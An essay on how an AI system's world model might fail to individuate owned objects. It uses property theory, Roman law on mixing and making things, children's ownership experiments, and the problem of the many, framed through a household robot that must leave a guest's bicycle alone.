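# Individuating owned objects when an AI's world model differs from human ontology

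## What does a property claim assume about objects?

A property claim states that a person has ownership rights in a particular thing, which impose duties on everyone else. People routinely make and respect such claims without asking what the thing is, where it ends, or whether it is the same thing it was yesterday. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may have different answers to those questions, or none. This matters for AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, because "do not take or damage what belongs to others" looks like one of the simplest rules a designer could give a machine.

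Suppose a guest leans their bicycle against the wall of the hall and tells the household robot to leave it alone. The robot has a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict what its actions will do. The model tracks masses, surfaces and forces accurately enough for the robot to work out that a push at one spot will make a certain stretch of metal roll forward. But bicycles are missing from the model's ontology, the kinds of things and properties that a mind or model uses to describe the world. Even if the robot can talk about bicycles because a separate language component handles its speech, the part that plans its movements doesn't use the concept.

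### The form of the rule

Written out, the rule that the guest relies on is roughly this:

*For every person p and every thing x: if p owns x and has not consented, do not take, use or damage x.*

The form is close to the account of property in *Reason or Mumbo Jumbo* (Harris 2002), a lecture on how common law judges reason. In this account, a property institution combines "trespassory rules", which forbid everyone except a privileged person or group to meddle with a resource, with a range of ownership interests that leave the privileged party free to use, control and pass it on. Harris imagines overhearing a stranger protest that he owns a rubber duck. The stranger may mean that whoever removed the duck wronged him, that he was free to dispose of it as he did, or that he bought it or received it as a gift. The first, protective meaning matters most for the robot, which can leave the bicycle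 alone without knowing where the guest bought it.

The variable x in the rule ranges over a domain, which is a collection of items. If the domain is the ordinary contents of a house, x can stand for the bicycle, an umbrella or a lamp. If the domain is points of space with a density at each, the guest owns nothing in it. The rule's condition is then never met, so the robot can take the bicycle apart without breaking the rule or causing a logical error.

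A domain can also contain too many items. If any collection of particles counts as an item, the hall contains the bicycle, the bicycle without one spoke, and the bicycle together with the air between its spokes. Someone has to specify which of these the guest owns, because owning all of them would give the guest a claim on some of the air in the hall.

### Four questions about x

Individuation means settling what counts as one thing, where it ends and how it differs from other things. For a rule about property, it helps to divide this task into four questions, because a model can get one right and another wrong.

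*What counts as one thing?* The guest thinks of the bicycle as one possession, but its wheels and saddle are also things, and a thief may want only the saddle. The robot needs to know that the whole bicycle counts as one item under the rule and that the rule also covers its parts.

*Where does it end?* The surface of the bicycle's frame is what philosophers call a bona fide boundary, which matches a physical discontinuity. Fiat boundaries, such as the line between two plots of land, exist because people laid them down. Even a bicycle's limits as a possession are not purely physical. If the guest has bolted on a neighbour's child seat, the seat is attached to the frame but still belongs to the neighbour.

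*When is it the same thing later?* The answer depends on the thing's persistence conditions, which are the changes it can undergo and still be the same thing. A bicycle survives getting a new tyre. Most people would say it also survives being taken apart for an afternoon, but not being crushed, even if every atom is still there.

A property claim assumes an answer to how many objects there are. If two bicycles of the same model lean against the wall and the guest owns one, the robot cannot satisfy the guest by leaving half of the total metal in place. It usually may not swap the bicycles either. A banknote is fungible, meaning that any other unit of the same kind can replace it, but few people see their own bicycle that way.

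An ordinary noun like "dog" answers all four questions, or enough of them to get by. Philosophers call such nouns sortals, and *Sortals* (Freund and Grandy, 2025) follows the idea from metaphysics into infant psychology and knowledge representation in computer science. On one common definition, one of at least six listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sortal gives a criterion for counting the items of its kind. "Dog" fits this definition because we can count dogs, but "water" gives us nothing to count. The same is true of "gold" and "coffee". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can ask how many coffees someone drank only because the context supplies a unit, the cup. A robot that represents the hall as quantities of steel, rubber and aluminium has no such unit for counting the objects in it.

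Philosophers disagree about whether the criteria of identity for different kinds of object can conflict. Some hold that identity is relative to a sortal, or kind term, so that two things might be the same ship but not the same wood. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, think that the criteria differ from kind to kind without ever conflicting. On either view, somebody who tracks only the wood may lose track of the ship. The same entry sets aside as extreme the view that nothing exists at more than an instant, but a machine might come close to it. Its world model could consist of a series of complete snapshots with rules for getting from one to the next, and predict very well, without marking any item in one snapshot as *the same item* as one in another. That information matters to a guest who wants the bicycle that was there last night.

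### Does a bundle of rights need a thing?

All of this assumes that ownership is about things, which many American lawyers would have disputed for much of the twentieth century. Munzer (2013), in *Property and Disagreement*, describes a consensus built on the work of the jurists Wesley Hohfeld and Tony Honoré, under which property is a bundle of rights or, more accurately, a set of normative relations between persons with respect to things. This shift of attention from things to persons is sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that calling Bob's car "his property" makes us think of a link between Bob and a car, when what matters is the duties that everyone owes Bob with respect to it. Similarly, other people owe the guest a duty to leave the guest's bicycle alone, and the robot acts on those people's behalf.

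*Property as the Law of Things* (Smith 2012) sets out Hohfeld's scheme of relations, in which a right in one person always corresponds to a duty in another, a privilege to the absence of a right, a power to a liability, and an immunity to a disability. The guest has a right that the host not ride the bicycle, a privilege to ride it, and a power to lend or sell it. Hohfeld treated a right against the whole world as many separate rights, each against a different person. Some later writers left the thing out of their accounts of property. Thomas Grey, whom Harris quotes, concluded that the concept of property had disintegrated and that specialists could easily do without the term.

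If that is right, a designer might hope that the robot needs only a list of what it may and may not do to whom, and not a theory of what a bicycle is.

I think most lists of the rights that make up ownership still depend on identifying the owned object. *Property law and economics* (Smith, 2024) gives the right to farm, the right to reside on land and the right to use an item of personal property as typical "sticks" in the bundle of rights. Each is a right to do something to or with something. A right to ride a bicycle is a right to ride a particular bicycle, and anyone who has to respect that right must be able to identify the bicycle. If its ownership is divided into ten rights, a robot has to identify the bicycle to respect each of them.

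A determined bundle theorist could try to rewrite the entries without nouns, as a table of forces that nobody may apply to certain regions of space at certain times. Smith allows that a complete list of use rights, holding between every pair of people in society, is an interesting thing to think about; he adds that actually drawing it up would be a potentially intractable problem. Sheer length may trouble a machine less than it troubles us. The deeper difficulty is that somebody must decide which regions go into the table, and must revise it whenever the guest cycles to the shops. The only way to do that is to follow the bicycle. The thing has gone from the wording of the rights and is still there in the procedure for writing them down. (This last step goes beyond Smith, whose own case rests on cost.)

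On his account, property law groups attributes that are useful together into a package, puts a boundary around it and hides most of what is inside from outsiders. A passer-by does not need to know who owns a car, whether a bank has a claim on it or what the owner wants it for to know not to take it. Strangers can therefore respect one another's property with very little information. But this depends on owner and stranger recognising the same packages. A robot without cars or bicycles in its ontology lacks that shared knowledge, so it has no object to which it can apply the rule "not mine, keep off".

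Shares, patents and bank balances are the bundle theorist's strongest examples, since they show that a thing in the legal sense need not be a physical object. But they must still be individuated. Harris points out that when a court orders money out of a debtor's account, it presupposes that the money belonged to that debtor and to nobody else. The court must also identify which account the order covers, and how much of it.

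### The bicycle and the guest's bicycle

A property claim requires a thing, but a good enough description of the physical world may not supply one. *Why Metaphysics Matters* (Ohavi, 2024) approaches this problem through a case from the Talmud. Someone lives in another person's courtyard without the owner's knowledge. The owner had no plans to rent it out, and the visitor does no damage. Later Jewish law settled that the visitor owes no rent. Most commentators gave the moral reason that it is wrong to insist on payment when one has lost nothing. A few gave the metaphysical reason that a person who sits in my chair without harming it sits in *a* chair, not in *my* chair.

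Ohavi does not accept this literally, since it would turn one chair into two objects with identical physical properties. He does keep the claims that property law regulates relations between persons through the use of objects, and that an owned object still has an existence its owner does not control. He then sorts statements about such an object into brute facts about its material, social facts about what people have made and recognise, and institutional facts that hold because of legal rules. For example, the same object can be a pile of stone and metal, a building, and somebody's private property. Stating that there is a building at a certain address is different from stating that Michael Jordan owns it, even though both statements refer to the same place.

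Ohavi has human neighbours in mind, so applying the point to machines is an inference, though it seems a fairly direct one. The robot's model covers the brute facts about the bicycle but leaves out the social fact that it is a bicycle and the institutional fact that it belongs to the guest. More physical detail will not supply the institutional fact. If the guest sells the bicycle to the host over dinner, the robot's duties change even though the bicycle is physically the same. The evidence of the sale is in what the two people said and perhaps in a receipt.

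The institutional thing can also have different boundaries from the physical one. In some places owners must clear snow from the public pavement next to their land, and an owner can complain of a nuisance that never physically enters the premises. Ohavi takes such cases to show that property has normative boundaries, which follow from the reasons for having the right. Some physical interactions with an owned object also fall outside property. A Toronto guide who earns her living by pointing out the CN Tower to tourists owes its owner nothing, because the tower is also part of the city's landscape. This affects how to read "use" in the rule. A robot that navigates by laser must bounce light off the bicycle every time it crosses the hall, in order to avoid it. If "use" meant any physical interaction that benefits the robot, the rule would forbid this.

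Parts of the argument are less helpful. If the robot rode the bicycle all night and returned it unharmed, the Talmudic minority would apparently find no wrong, but most guests would. Ohavi calls the minority view radical because it undermines the idea of trespass, and he says that one can keep trespass and still accept his two claims. Keeping trespass is safer for a machine. He also wavers over whether there are two entities or one entity with an added status. The second reading would suit an engineer better, because the system could track objects and keep a separate register of owners. The snow and nuisance examples suggest that this will not always work, because the register would sometimes need its own boundaries.

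### Three ways to fail

A machine can get into the robot's position through an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent replaces the world model in which its goal or rule was defined. For example, the robot's original model might have had an item for each bicycle, and its designers might have written the rule in terms of those items. If an update then gave the robot the finer model of masses and forces, the rule would still refer to bicycle items, but the new model would contain none.

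Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a human concept refers to inside an agent's world model. It arises whether or not the agent has had an ontological crisis. Much of a world model consists of unlabeled latent variables, which the model infers to explain its observations but does not observe directly. One of these variables might correspond neatly to the guest's bicycle. The bicycle might also be a pattern spread over thousands of variables, or the model might predict everything it needs to without any such pattern.

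When the robot wrongs the guest, then, the fault can lie in three different places.

The robot may be unable to find the bicycle. If nothing in its model corresponds to "bicycle", the rule applies to nothing in that model, and the robot treats the metal in the hall like any other metal. It might leave the bicycle alone for months because it had no reason to move it, and an observer would take this for obedience.

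A robot may also identify an object in roughly the right place but draw its boundaries differently from the way its owner does. It might keep the frame of a guest's bicycle but throw out the front wheel, which the guest had taken off and propped beside it. It might repair the bicycle by replacing so many parts that the guest no longer recognises it. It could also include too much. If it counted the wall as part of the bicycle, it would refuse to let anybody paint the hall. Such errors are hard to catch by testing typical cases, because two ways of drawing the boundaries can agree on every bicycle that is whole and stands by itself.

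The robot may instead pick out the bicycle exactly as the guest does, follow it through repairs and count it correctly, but not register that it belongs to anyone. It then lends the bicycle to the next person who asks. Better perception of the bicycle would not help, because the robot is missing a fact about what the guest and the other people in the house have agreed.

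## How do law and common sense decide what counts as one owned thing?

People can agree on where a bicycle ends without a theory of objects because they share working rules about such things. Most of these rules go unspoken until somebody disputes one, so the law is the best record of them. Roman law is especially useful because its jurists argued over small, concrete cases and gave their reasons. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian had lawyers compile the Digest, a vast collection of excerpts from earlier jurists, and the Institutes, a textbook for students. Moyle (1913) translates the textbook into English in *The Institutes of Justinian*, and Scott (1932) translates the excerpts in *The Digest or Pandects*. Scott's translation is often criticized, so little should depend on a single English word in it.

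Almost all of the jurists' reasons involve physical facts, but these facts seldom decide a case alone. Two cases with the same physical facts can even be decided differently.

### A stone, a ship and a flock

Under Roman law, someone who possessed a thing in good faith for a set period could become its owner, a process called usucaption. The jurist Pomponius considered what happens when a possessor builds a stack of roof tiles into a house shortly before the period ends. He began by sorting things into three kinds. A unitary thing, such as a stone or a piece of timber, is all of one substance. A composite thing, such as a house, a ship or a cupboard, has parts that touch and hold together. A collection, such as a legion or a flock, has separate members that share only a name.

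Unitary things raised no doubts about acquiring ownership through possession. On composite things Pomponius, in Scott's translation, cites the earlier jurist Labeo. If a man builds tiles or columns into a house ten days before he would have acquired them, he still acquires them if he keeps possession of the house. Someone who possesses a ring possesses both the gold and the gem, and can acquire both. But the sheep in a flock must each be acquired separately. If a shepherd buys twenty in good faith and one was stolen, he cannot acquire that one however long he keeps it.

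Javolenus, another jurist in the Digest, held that the buyer of a house possesses the house and none of its materials separately. Otherwise the buyer would acquire the beams after the period for movable goods and the ground after the longer period for land, and Javolenus thought it absurd to acquire one thing at two different times. If the house later came down, the years the beams had spent in it would not count towards acquiring them as beams. This is hard to reconcile with Labeo's ten days. The two jurists disagree about whether a house's materials count as separate possessions while it stands, though they agree about how it is put together.

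Under the Institutes, a person who has the right to use someone else's flock and keep its produce must use the young to replace any animals that die. This duty makes sense only if the flock itself is supposed to last. So a flock counts as one thing when deciding whether its user has looked after it, but as many when deciding who owns a given sheep. A robot with a single fixed inventory of objects would get one of these wrong. To get both right, a robot would need to keep both descriptions and know which one a particular duty concerns.

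### When every plank is new

The jurist Publius Alfenus Varus, consul in 39 BC, considered whether a case was still the same case after several of its judges had dropped out and been replaced. He answered that it would be the same even if every judge had changed. Similarly, he said, a legion survives the death and replacement of many of its soldiers, a people is the same people it was a century ago though nobody from that time may be alive, and a ship is the same ship even after repairs have replaced every plank. Anyone who denied this, he adds in Scott's translation, would have to say that we are not the persons we were a year ago, since according to the philosophers tiny particles leave our bodies every day and others replace them.

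An abstract for a lecture at the Collège de France traces this reasoning to the Greek philosophers' division of bodies, which Pomponius also used, and connects the case with the puzzle of the ship of Theseus. Alfenus had the more practical purpose of finding out whether a trial could go on.

His remark about bodies is the most useful part for thinking about a machine whose model tracks matter. In such a model, both the repaired ship and its owner become different objects as their matter is replaced. Under a property rule that followed particles, the guest as well as the bicycle would eventually count as different.

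Alfenus concludes that a thing stays the same as long as its outward appearance (*species*, which can also mean form or kind) does. On any of these readings, the test is too broad on its own. A thief could replace the guest's bicycle in the hall with another of the same model without changing its appearance, form or kind. In Alfenus's examples, new parts are added to an existing thing, but he does not state this as a condition. A designer would have to add that condition, perhaps by requiring each repair to leave most of the bicycle in place.

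### Making something from another person's material

Two schools of Roman jurists disagreed about who owns a vase that a silversmith makes from someone else's silver without asking. Proculus and his followers gave the vase to the silversmith, because it had not existed before and so had belonged to nobody. Sabinus and his followers gave it to the owner of the silver, because nobody can make a thing without material. The dispute depends on whether the vase counts as a new item, as the Proculians thought, or as the same silver in another shape, as the Sabinians did. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle using the example of a statue and the clay it is made of.

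Under the compromise Justinian's lawyers adopted, a new object belongs to the owner of the material if it can be turned back into that material, and otherwise to the maker. A vessel made from your silver can be melted down, so it is yours. Wine cannot be turned back into grapes, or oil into olives, so whoever pressed them owns the result. A maker who mixes his own wine with your honey to make mead undoubtedly owns the mead under the Institutes, because he supplied some of the material as well as the labour.

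The sources differ on how to apply this test. The Institutes give grain threshed from someone else's sheaves as an example of a new thing that cannot be turned back into its original material. Gaius, whose discussion of the same rule is in the Digest, disagreed. He thought the grain was already complete in the ear, so threshing it makes nothing new. Cloth is also a doubtful case. The Institutes mention cloth made from someone else's wool but don't say whether it can be turned back, while a passage in the Digest holds that a garment made of stolen wool is stolen property, because one should look to the original material.

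The compromise would have an odd result if applied to a household robot. A coat hook that the robot bent from the guest's steel rod would belong to the guest, but a loaf that it baked from the guest's flour would belong to whoever counted as the maker. A robot that checked only who currently owns each thing could then take anyone's materials, as long as it transformed them thoroughly enough.

Under the Institutes, when a man weaves another's purple thread into his own cloth, the thread becomes part of the cloth and its owner cannot get it back. According to Moyle's translation, however, the owner can still sue the thief for theft and claim compensation. A rule for machines would likewise need to keep someone liable for taking an object even after it has ceased to exist as a separate thing, which means keeping a record of where material came from.

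### Ten litres and thirty

The jurists' rules on mixing come closest to deriving ownership from physics, but they are also the clearest evidence that the jurists did not derive it that way.

Suppose A has ten litres of wine, B has thirty of the same quality, and both lots end up in one vat. According to the Institutes, A and B now own the forty litres in common, whether they agreed to the mixing or it happened by accident. The text does not work out the shares, but on the natural reading A has a quarter and B three quarters. No particular litre is A's. If the vat leaks eight litres, they bear the loss in proportion, which leaves A with a quarter of the remaining thirty-two litres, or eight, and B with twenty-four.

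Now suppose that ten litres of A's wheat and thirty of B's run together by accident. This time nothing becomes common property. The grains are still separate bodies and their substance has not changed, so A still owns the same grains, just as he would still own his sheep if they wandered into B's flock, but nobody can tell which grains are his. If mice eat eight litres, the loss strictly falls on whoever owned those grains, and they could all have been A's.

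In theory A still owns his particular grains, but no court could pick them out, so in practice he recovers a quantity of wheat. If B keeps the whole heap, the Institutes let A sue for his part, and the judge decides what quality of wheat each man had. Suppose A put in ten litres worth one coin a litre, and B put in thirty litres worth two coins a litre. The heap is then worth seventy coins, or 1.75 coins a litre, so giving A ten litres would overpay him. Dividing by value gives him about 5.7 litres, which are worth the same ten coins as the wheat he put in. The Institutes don't give a formula, so this arithmetic is only one way the judge could divide the heap.

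In a third version, A and B agree to pour their wheat together. Under the Institutes, the heap is then common property, like the wine. The grains are as separate as they were in the accident, and only the agreement is different. An agent that recorded the position of every grain but did not know about the agreement could not tell whether A and B each owned their own grains or owned the whole heap in common.

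### Lines in the ground

Grain and silver at least have surfaces. Along the line between two gardens there may be nothing at all to find, since the same soil lies on both sides. Smith and Zaibert (2001), in *The Metaphysics of Real Estate*, argue that dividing land into parcels is more than a piece of geometry. On their account real estate is a historical product of dealings among people, their political, legal and economic institutions, and the physical environment. (The Smith here is the philosopher Barry Smith. Henry Smith, who defended the law of things, is a different author.)

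Many parcels have both fiat and bona fide boundaries. For example, a field may meet its neighbours at surveyed lines on three sides and run down to a river bank on the fourth. Fiat also determines how far up a parcel extends into the air.

In Roman law, soil that a river deposited little by little belonged to the owner of the land it built up, so the boundary moved with the bank. A piece of land that the current tore away and carried downstream all at once stayed with its first owner, until it had lain against the neighbour's land long enough for its trees to take root there. The jurist Florentinus reports that the right to gradual deposits, called alluvion, did not apply to land with fixed boundaries. He quotes the earlier jurist Trebatius, who explained that when Rome granted conquered land to individuals, it fixed the limits so that people could know what it had given, to whom, what it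 had sold and what was still public.

When two neighbouring fields on the same bank receive the same silt, the law may count it as part of one field but not the other, because of how the state granted them. The law can also treat a shoreline like a surveyed line. For example, the Digest holds that lakes and ponds keep their original boundaries even when they swell or shrink.

Whether an owned thing still exists, like how far it extends, depends on how people classify it rather than on physics. If a flood covers a field for a season and then recedes, the owner has his land back, because flooding does not alter what the land is. If instead the river moves its bed onto the field, covers all of it and later returns to its old course, then strictly speaking the owner has lost the land, because it has ceased to exist in its original form. Gaius states this rule and immediately says that it would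 be harsh to insist on it. Both fields were under water and came out again, and the difference is whether people regarded the water as a temporary flood or as a river.

### Tests that assume human eyes and hands

Several of these rules depend on what an ordinary person can see or do, though the jurists had no reason to notice that. Alluvion is soil added so gradually that nobody can perceive how much has come at any moment. A swarm of bees that leaves your hive remains yours while you can see it and pursue it without difficulty. After that, it belongs to whoever catches it. (Geese are tame by nature, so they remain yours even after you lose sight of them.) The rule about making new things depends on whether somebody can undo the work.

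That last test depends on what craftsmen can do. In Scott's translation, the jurist Callistratus says that if you and I melt my copper and your silver into one vessel, it does not become our common property, because craftsmen can separate the metals again. On his view, an improvement in metallurgy could change who owns what. Gaius and the Institutes instead treat a melted mixture of gold and silver as common property, without mentioning whether anyone could separate it.

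No jurist had to consider how the test would work for an observer who could see and do far more than a human, so what follows is an inference. A robot with good instruments could measure the silt arriving each hour, keep a swarm in view across a county and separate alloys that a silversmith could not. If it applied the Roman words using its own abilities, silt deposits would almost never count as alluvion, escaped bees would still belong to their keeper miles away, and fewer made things would count as new. Wine is the extreme case, since a chemist could say that its molecules stay as distinct as grains of wheat. To reach the results people expect, the robot would have to judge by what a person could perceive, follow or undo, which requires a model of human abilities as well as of the objects.

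### One thing for the sake of strangers

Roman law often treats one owned thing as absorbed into another. If a man builds on his own land with somebody else's timber, he owns the building, because the law treats a building as part of the land it stands on. The timber's owner keeps only a dormant ownership while the building stands. An ancient statute, the Twelve Tables, bars him from pulling it down to recover the timber, but entitles him to double the timber's value. If he has not claimed that and the building collapses, he can take the timber back.

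This fits Henry Smith's argument that packaging reduces the information strangers need. If a house had 2,000 components, each with a separate owner, and 500 people dealt with the house in a year, they would need a million pieces of information in total to know the owner's wishes about each component. If the whole plot is one thing, each person needs to know only that it belongs to someone else. Javolenus's complaint about acquiring beams and soil at different times is related, although he appeals to absurdity and doesn't mention the burden on strangers.

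Saving information explains why there should be one thing at the end, but it explains much less about who should own it. Under the Institutes, purple thread woven into cloth belongs to the cloth's owner, even when the thread is worth more. Writing belongs to the owner of the parchment, even if the letters are gold, so if Titius writes a poem on your parchment, you own the result. With a painting, the painter gets the board, because it would be ridiculous to treat a work by Apelles as an accessory of a worthless plank. Whoever chose between these rules was thinking about merit, since a stranger would know equally well to keep off the painted board under either one.

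The geographer Nicholas Blomley objects that real boundary practice is messier than the law of things suggests. For example, neighbours let a hedge stand a little over the line, share a drive, or look after a strip of verge that neither of them owns. Under Roman law, a tree near a boundary that sends some of its roots into the adjoining land becomes the common property of both landowners, and one jurist adds that their shares depend on how much of each tract it occupies. If all of its roots grow into the neighbour's soil, then even though the trunk has not moved, the tree becomes the neighbour's property.

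A defender of the law of things can reply that these arrangements hold among a few people who know each other and can learn the details, while everyone else relies on the simple signal. That seems right for passers-by, but it is less helpful for designing a household robot. A delivery drone is a passer-by to most property, and might do well enough with a map of parcels and an instruction to keep off. A household robot is more like a neighbour. It has to take into account that the child seat on the guest's bicycle belongs to somebody else, that anyone may borrow the host's umbrella, and that nobody minds the hedge.

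### What kind of concept is ownership?

In *Property's Boundaries*, Toomey (2023) addresses a related problem, which kinds of thing people can own at all. Courts have to decide this for embryos, corpses, tissue samples and personal data, and he complains that the bundle theory gives them no guidance because it makes the boundaries of property a matter of policy. He argues that ownership is a relation of absolute control, so nobody can own something that nobody could in principle control in this way. In his view, judges do not invent this concept, which exists outside the law. He suggests that it could be metaphysically real, a category of human cognition, or a social practice that people follow independently of the courts.

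Toomey is writing about judges, but where a machine should look for ownership also depends on which possibility is true. If ownership is metaphysically real, a sufficiently good model of the world ought to contain it, regardless of who built the model or why. If it is a category of human thought, the machine has to learn how people's minds sort things, and a being with a different mind could understand everything else about the world and still miss it. If it is a social practice, the machine has to observe what particular communities do and expect the answer to change from place to place. The two heaps of wheat count against the view that ownership follows from the matter alone, but not against a realism that includes agreements between people as part of what is real.

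Toomey's best-known example shows how a judgment about identity can decide a case. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour for research without her consent. The cells kept reproducing outside the body and became the HeLa line, on which much of biotechnology relies. Her estate sued the company Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021. Toomey argues that Lacks owned the cells of her tumour, which a person can control, but that her estate has never owned the HeLa line. He says the line is not identical with those cells and shares only their genetic information, which nobody can own.

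The step from "not identical" to "not hers" seems too quick. A calf is not identical with its mother, but under the Institutes whoever owns the mother also owns the calf. Toomey could answer that a rule about offspring is added to the concept of ownership rather than part of it. Still, a system that correctly identified two things as distinct would still have to determine whether the owner of one has a claim on the other.

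### Who owns the clay elephant?

Experiments with children offer some evidence on whether ownership is a category of human thought, since three-year-olds don't know property law. Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood (2010), in *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer by Preschool Children and Adults*, used modelling clay to test the question that divided the Sabinians and the Proculians. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property*, the experimenter and the participant each received a set of clay animals, such as blue ducks or red butterflies. Each then borrowed one of the other's animals and either held it for a while, cut a small piece off it, or used cookie cutters to turn it into something new. The participants, three- and four-year-olds and adults, then judged who owned the result.

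Both age groups were more likely to transfer ownership to the borrower after creative work than after holding or snipping, and the effect was significantly stronger in the children. Scientific American's *Passion for Possessions* describes an example from Bruce Hood's laboratory, in which a three-year-old says without hesitation that the modelling dough is Pat's and that the butterfly she has just made from it is hers.

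The children reached the Proculian result by different reasoning. Proculus argued that the maker owns the object because it is new. In the experiment, turning a clay duck into a different duck was enough to shift ownership, and turning it into an elephant shifted it only somewhat more. A change in what the object was served as a secondary cue, and time spent handling it had no effect. The children seem to have considered what somebody had done to the clay more than whether the old object had ceased to exist. For an AI, people's judgments about who now owns an object are therefore poor evidence of whether they think it is still the same object.

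The effect also appears outside Britain, though unevenly. In *The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures*, Kanngiesser, Itakura and Hood (2014) found that Japanese preschoolers gave new objects to their creators when they were making things themselves, while Japanese adults did not. When participants watched videos of other people's quarrels, the Japanese adults sided with the creator but the preschoolers did not. British participants of both ages sided with the creator in the video task. The Japanese adults' judgments in that task make it hard to believe, as a general account, the Association for Psychological Science's earlier suggestion that adults replace the childhood intuition with formal law.

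Li, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Transfer Types on Labor's Role in Ownership Judgments*, asked Chinese children aged three to five and adults who owned an object that one person had made from another's material, and varied whether the worker had taken or borrowed the material. Three-year-olds favoured neither party. Four- and five-year-olds tended to give the object to the worker if he had taken the material, but were less inclined to if he had borrowed it, perhaps because people are more aware that a borrowed thing has to be returned. Adults favoured the original possessor in both cases. The way the material changed hands had a sizeable effect (partial eta squared 0.14, a measure of the share of variation linked to one factor), and age had a larger one (0.22).

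In *How you get it matters*, adults also considered how the person who altered an object had acquired it. They were more likely to support the original owner if that person had stolen or borrowed the object, and less likely if the person had found it and did not know that it had an owner. The clay or wood might be in the same state in all three cases. In *Not by labor alone*, participants were more willing to give a work to the artist, rather than to the owner of the materials, when the materials were cheap. This resembles the Institutes' reason for giving Apelles the board, but not their rule about gold letters.

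The experiments fit a mixture of Toomey's second and third possibilities. Creative work shifts people's judgments about ownership in Britain, China and Japan, which suggests a shared disposition, but the size of the shift varies with age, country and how the experimenters asked the question. For a robot dealing with adults, the safest default these studies support is that reworked material still belongs to its original owner, at least where the person who reworked it took or borrowed it knowing it was not theirs.

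Owning an object seems to help three-year-olds keep track of which object it is, which complicates the order followed so far, with objects first and owners afterwards. In *Tracking the actions and possessions of agents*, Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014) showed three-year-olds and adults sets of objects and told them either that one object in each set belonged to them or that it had a certain name. The experimenters then moved the objects. Adults kept track of the right object in every condition, while children did so more often when they had learned that it was theirs.

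## What is owned when a thing is described as molecules?

Unlike those three-year-olds, a robot that modelled every particle in the room could in principle follow every object in it, whoever the owner was. Its designer might therefore hope to do without cups and bicycles, and to state the property rule in terms that the model already contains:

*For every person p and every particle x: if p owns x and has not consented, do not disturb x.*

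This is a particle rule, whereas the ordinary rule, in which x stands for a cup or a bicycle, is an object rule. The particle rule allows some of the most obvious ways of wronging a guest and forbids almost everything a robot could do, even though it looks safer because it seems to protect every particle of the guest's property.

### Which atoms are the cup?

Somebody first has to tell the robot which particles the guest owns. Nearly all the atoms in the guest's cup are clearly part of it, but a few are working loose at the surface, and a few from yesterday's tea have lodged in the glaze. If 100 atoms are neither clearly part of the cup nor clearly separate from it, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to choose which of them to include. Any of these selections, together with the rest of the cup, has the shape, weight and uses of a cup, so each gives an equally good candidate for the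 guest's one cup.

The puzzle comes from the philosopher Peter Unger, who published it in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, P. T. Geach raised a similar problem at about the same time. The encyclopedia's example is a cloud, which can look sharp-edged from the ground. Up close, thousands of droplets are neither definitely part of the cloud nor definitely outside it, and the cloud's core plus any selection of these droplets looks like a cloud and produces rain like one.

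A sharper definition of "cup" would not by itself solve the problem. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger says the key ideas of his 1980 paper have little to do with vagueness or with the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. A definition could be perfectly sharp (a fired clay vessel with a handle, weighing between 290 and 310 grams) and still fit every candidate. To leave only one, it would need a tie-breaker, such as "the largest such set of atoms that all hang together".

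David Lewis's 1993 reply, "Many, but Almost One", offers two solutions, and López de Sa explains in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* that Lewis meant them to work together. In the first, exactly one candidate is the cup (Lewis's example was a cat), but it is indeterminate which. Philosophers often spell this out by calling a statement true if it holds however we settle the doubtful cases. "The guest owns exactly one cup" is then true, while "the guest owns this loose atom" is neither true nor false. In the second, all the candidates are cups, but so nearly identical that we count them as one. A 300-gram cup contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, and any two of the candidates differ by at most 100 atoms.

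Lewis was not writing about property, but his idea of indeterminacy suggests a sensible policy for the robot. Smashing the cup smashes every candidate, so it wrongs the guest regardless of where the cup's boundary lies. Wiping off a loose atom affects only some of the candidates, so the robot can go ahead. The particle rule doesn't allow this policy, because under it the guest either owns each atom or doesn't. If the guest owns the doubtful atoms, the robot may not wash the cup, and even if the guest doesn't, washing will still remove a few atoms that the guest does own.

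The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also surveys more radical solutions, including nihilism, on which there are no cups at all, and overpopulation, on which there are vast numbers of them. Taken literally, nihilism would leave the guest with nothing to own, and overpopulation would turn the theft of one cup into some 10³⁰ thefts. No court would sentence a thief on either basis, so even an agent that accepted one of these theories would need to count cups as people do.

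### Two owners for one lump

The problem of the many is that too many sets of particles qualify as what we would count as a single object. A statue and the clay it consists of raise the reverse problem, because one set of particles seems to make up two objects.

On Monday Ana delivers a lump of clay to Ben's studio, and on Tuesday Ben models it into a horse. The horse and the lump now have the same particles in the same places. On Wednesday a shelf falls and squashes the clay flat, which destroys the horse but not the lump. If Ben had instead snapped off a leg, thrown it away and made another from fresh clay, the horse would have survived, but the lump would have lost part of itself.

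Many philosophers conclude that the horse and the lump were two things all along, since one thing cannot both survive a squashing and fail to survive it. Others reply that the studio contained one object that can be described in two ways, and that whether it "survives" a change depends on which description we have in mind. Still others think objects extend through time, so the horse and the lump overlap for a day, as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac.

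Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed that the horse is his but the clay stays hers until he pays for it. (The Roman rule for a vase made from someone else's silver gave the vase to one person, but a contract can give something to both.) A robot tidying the studio presses the horse into the clay bin. Ana still has all her clay, but Ben has lost his horse. If the particle rule lists Ana as the owner of every particle, then the robot has at most disturbed Ana's property, and Ben has no complaint. Listing them both as owners of every particle helps little, because the rule still doesn't distinguish the changes that harm Ben from those that harm Ana.

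The designer could add persistence conditions for what each owner owns. This would work whichever philosophers are right about how many objects there were, but it would also put the horse and the lump back into the robot's ontology under another name.

### Are they still the same molecules?

The particle rule also assumes that the robot can tell which particle is which. This is nearly true for a cup on a shelf, since the atoms in fired clay mostly stay in place, but not for a glass of water, because water molecules constantly pass hydrogen nuclei (single protons) to their neighbours. In neutral water, a molecule keeps a given proton for only about a millisecond on average. A second after the guest fills a glass, hardly any molecule in it has the two protons it started with. The guest still has a glass of water, but "the molecules that the guest poured" no longer refers to anything unless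 somebody stipulates that a molecule remains the same one as long as it has the same oxygen atom.

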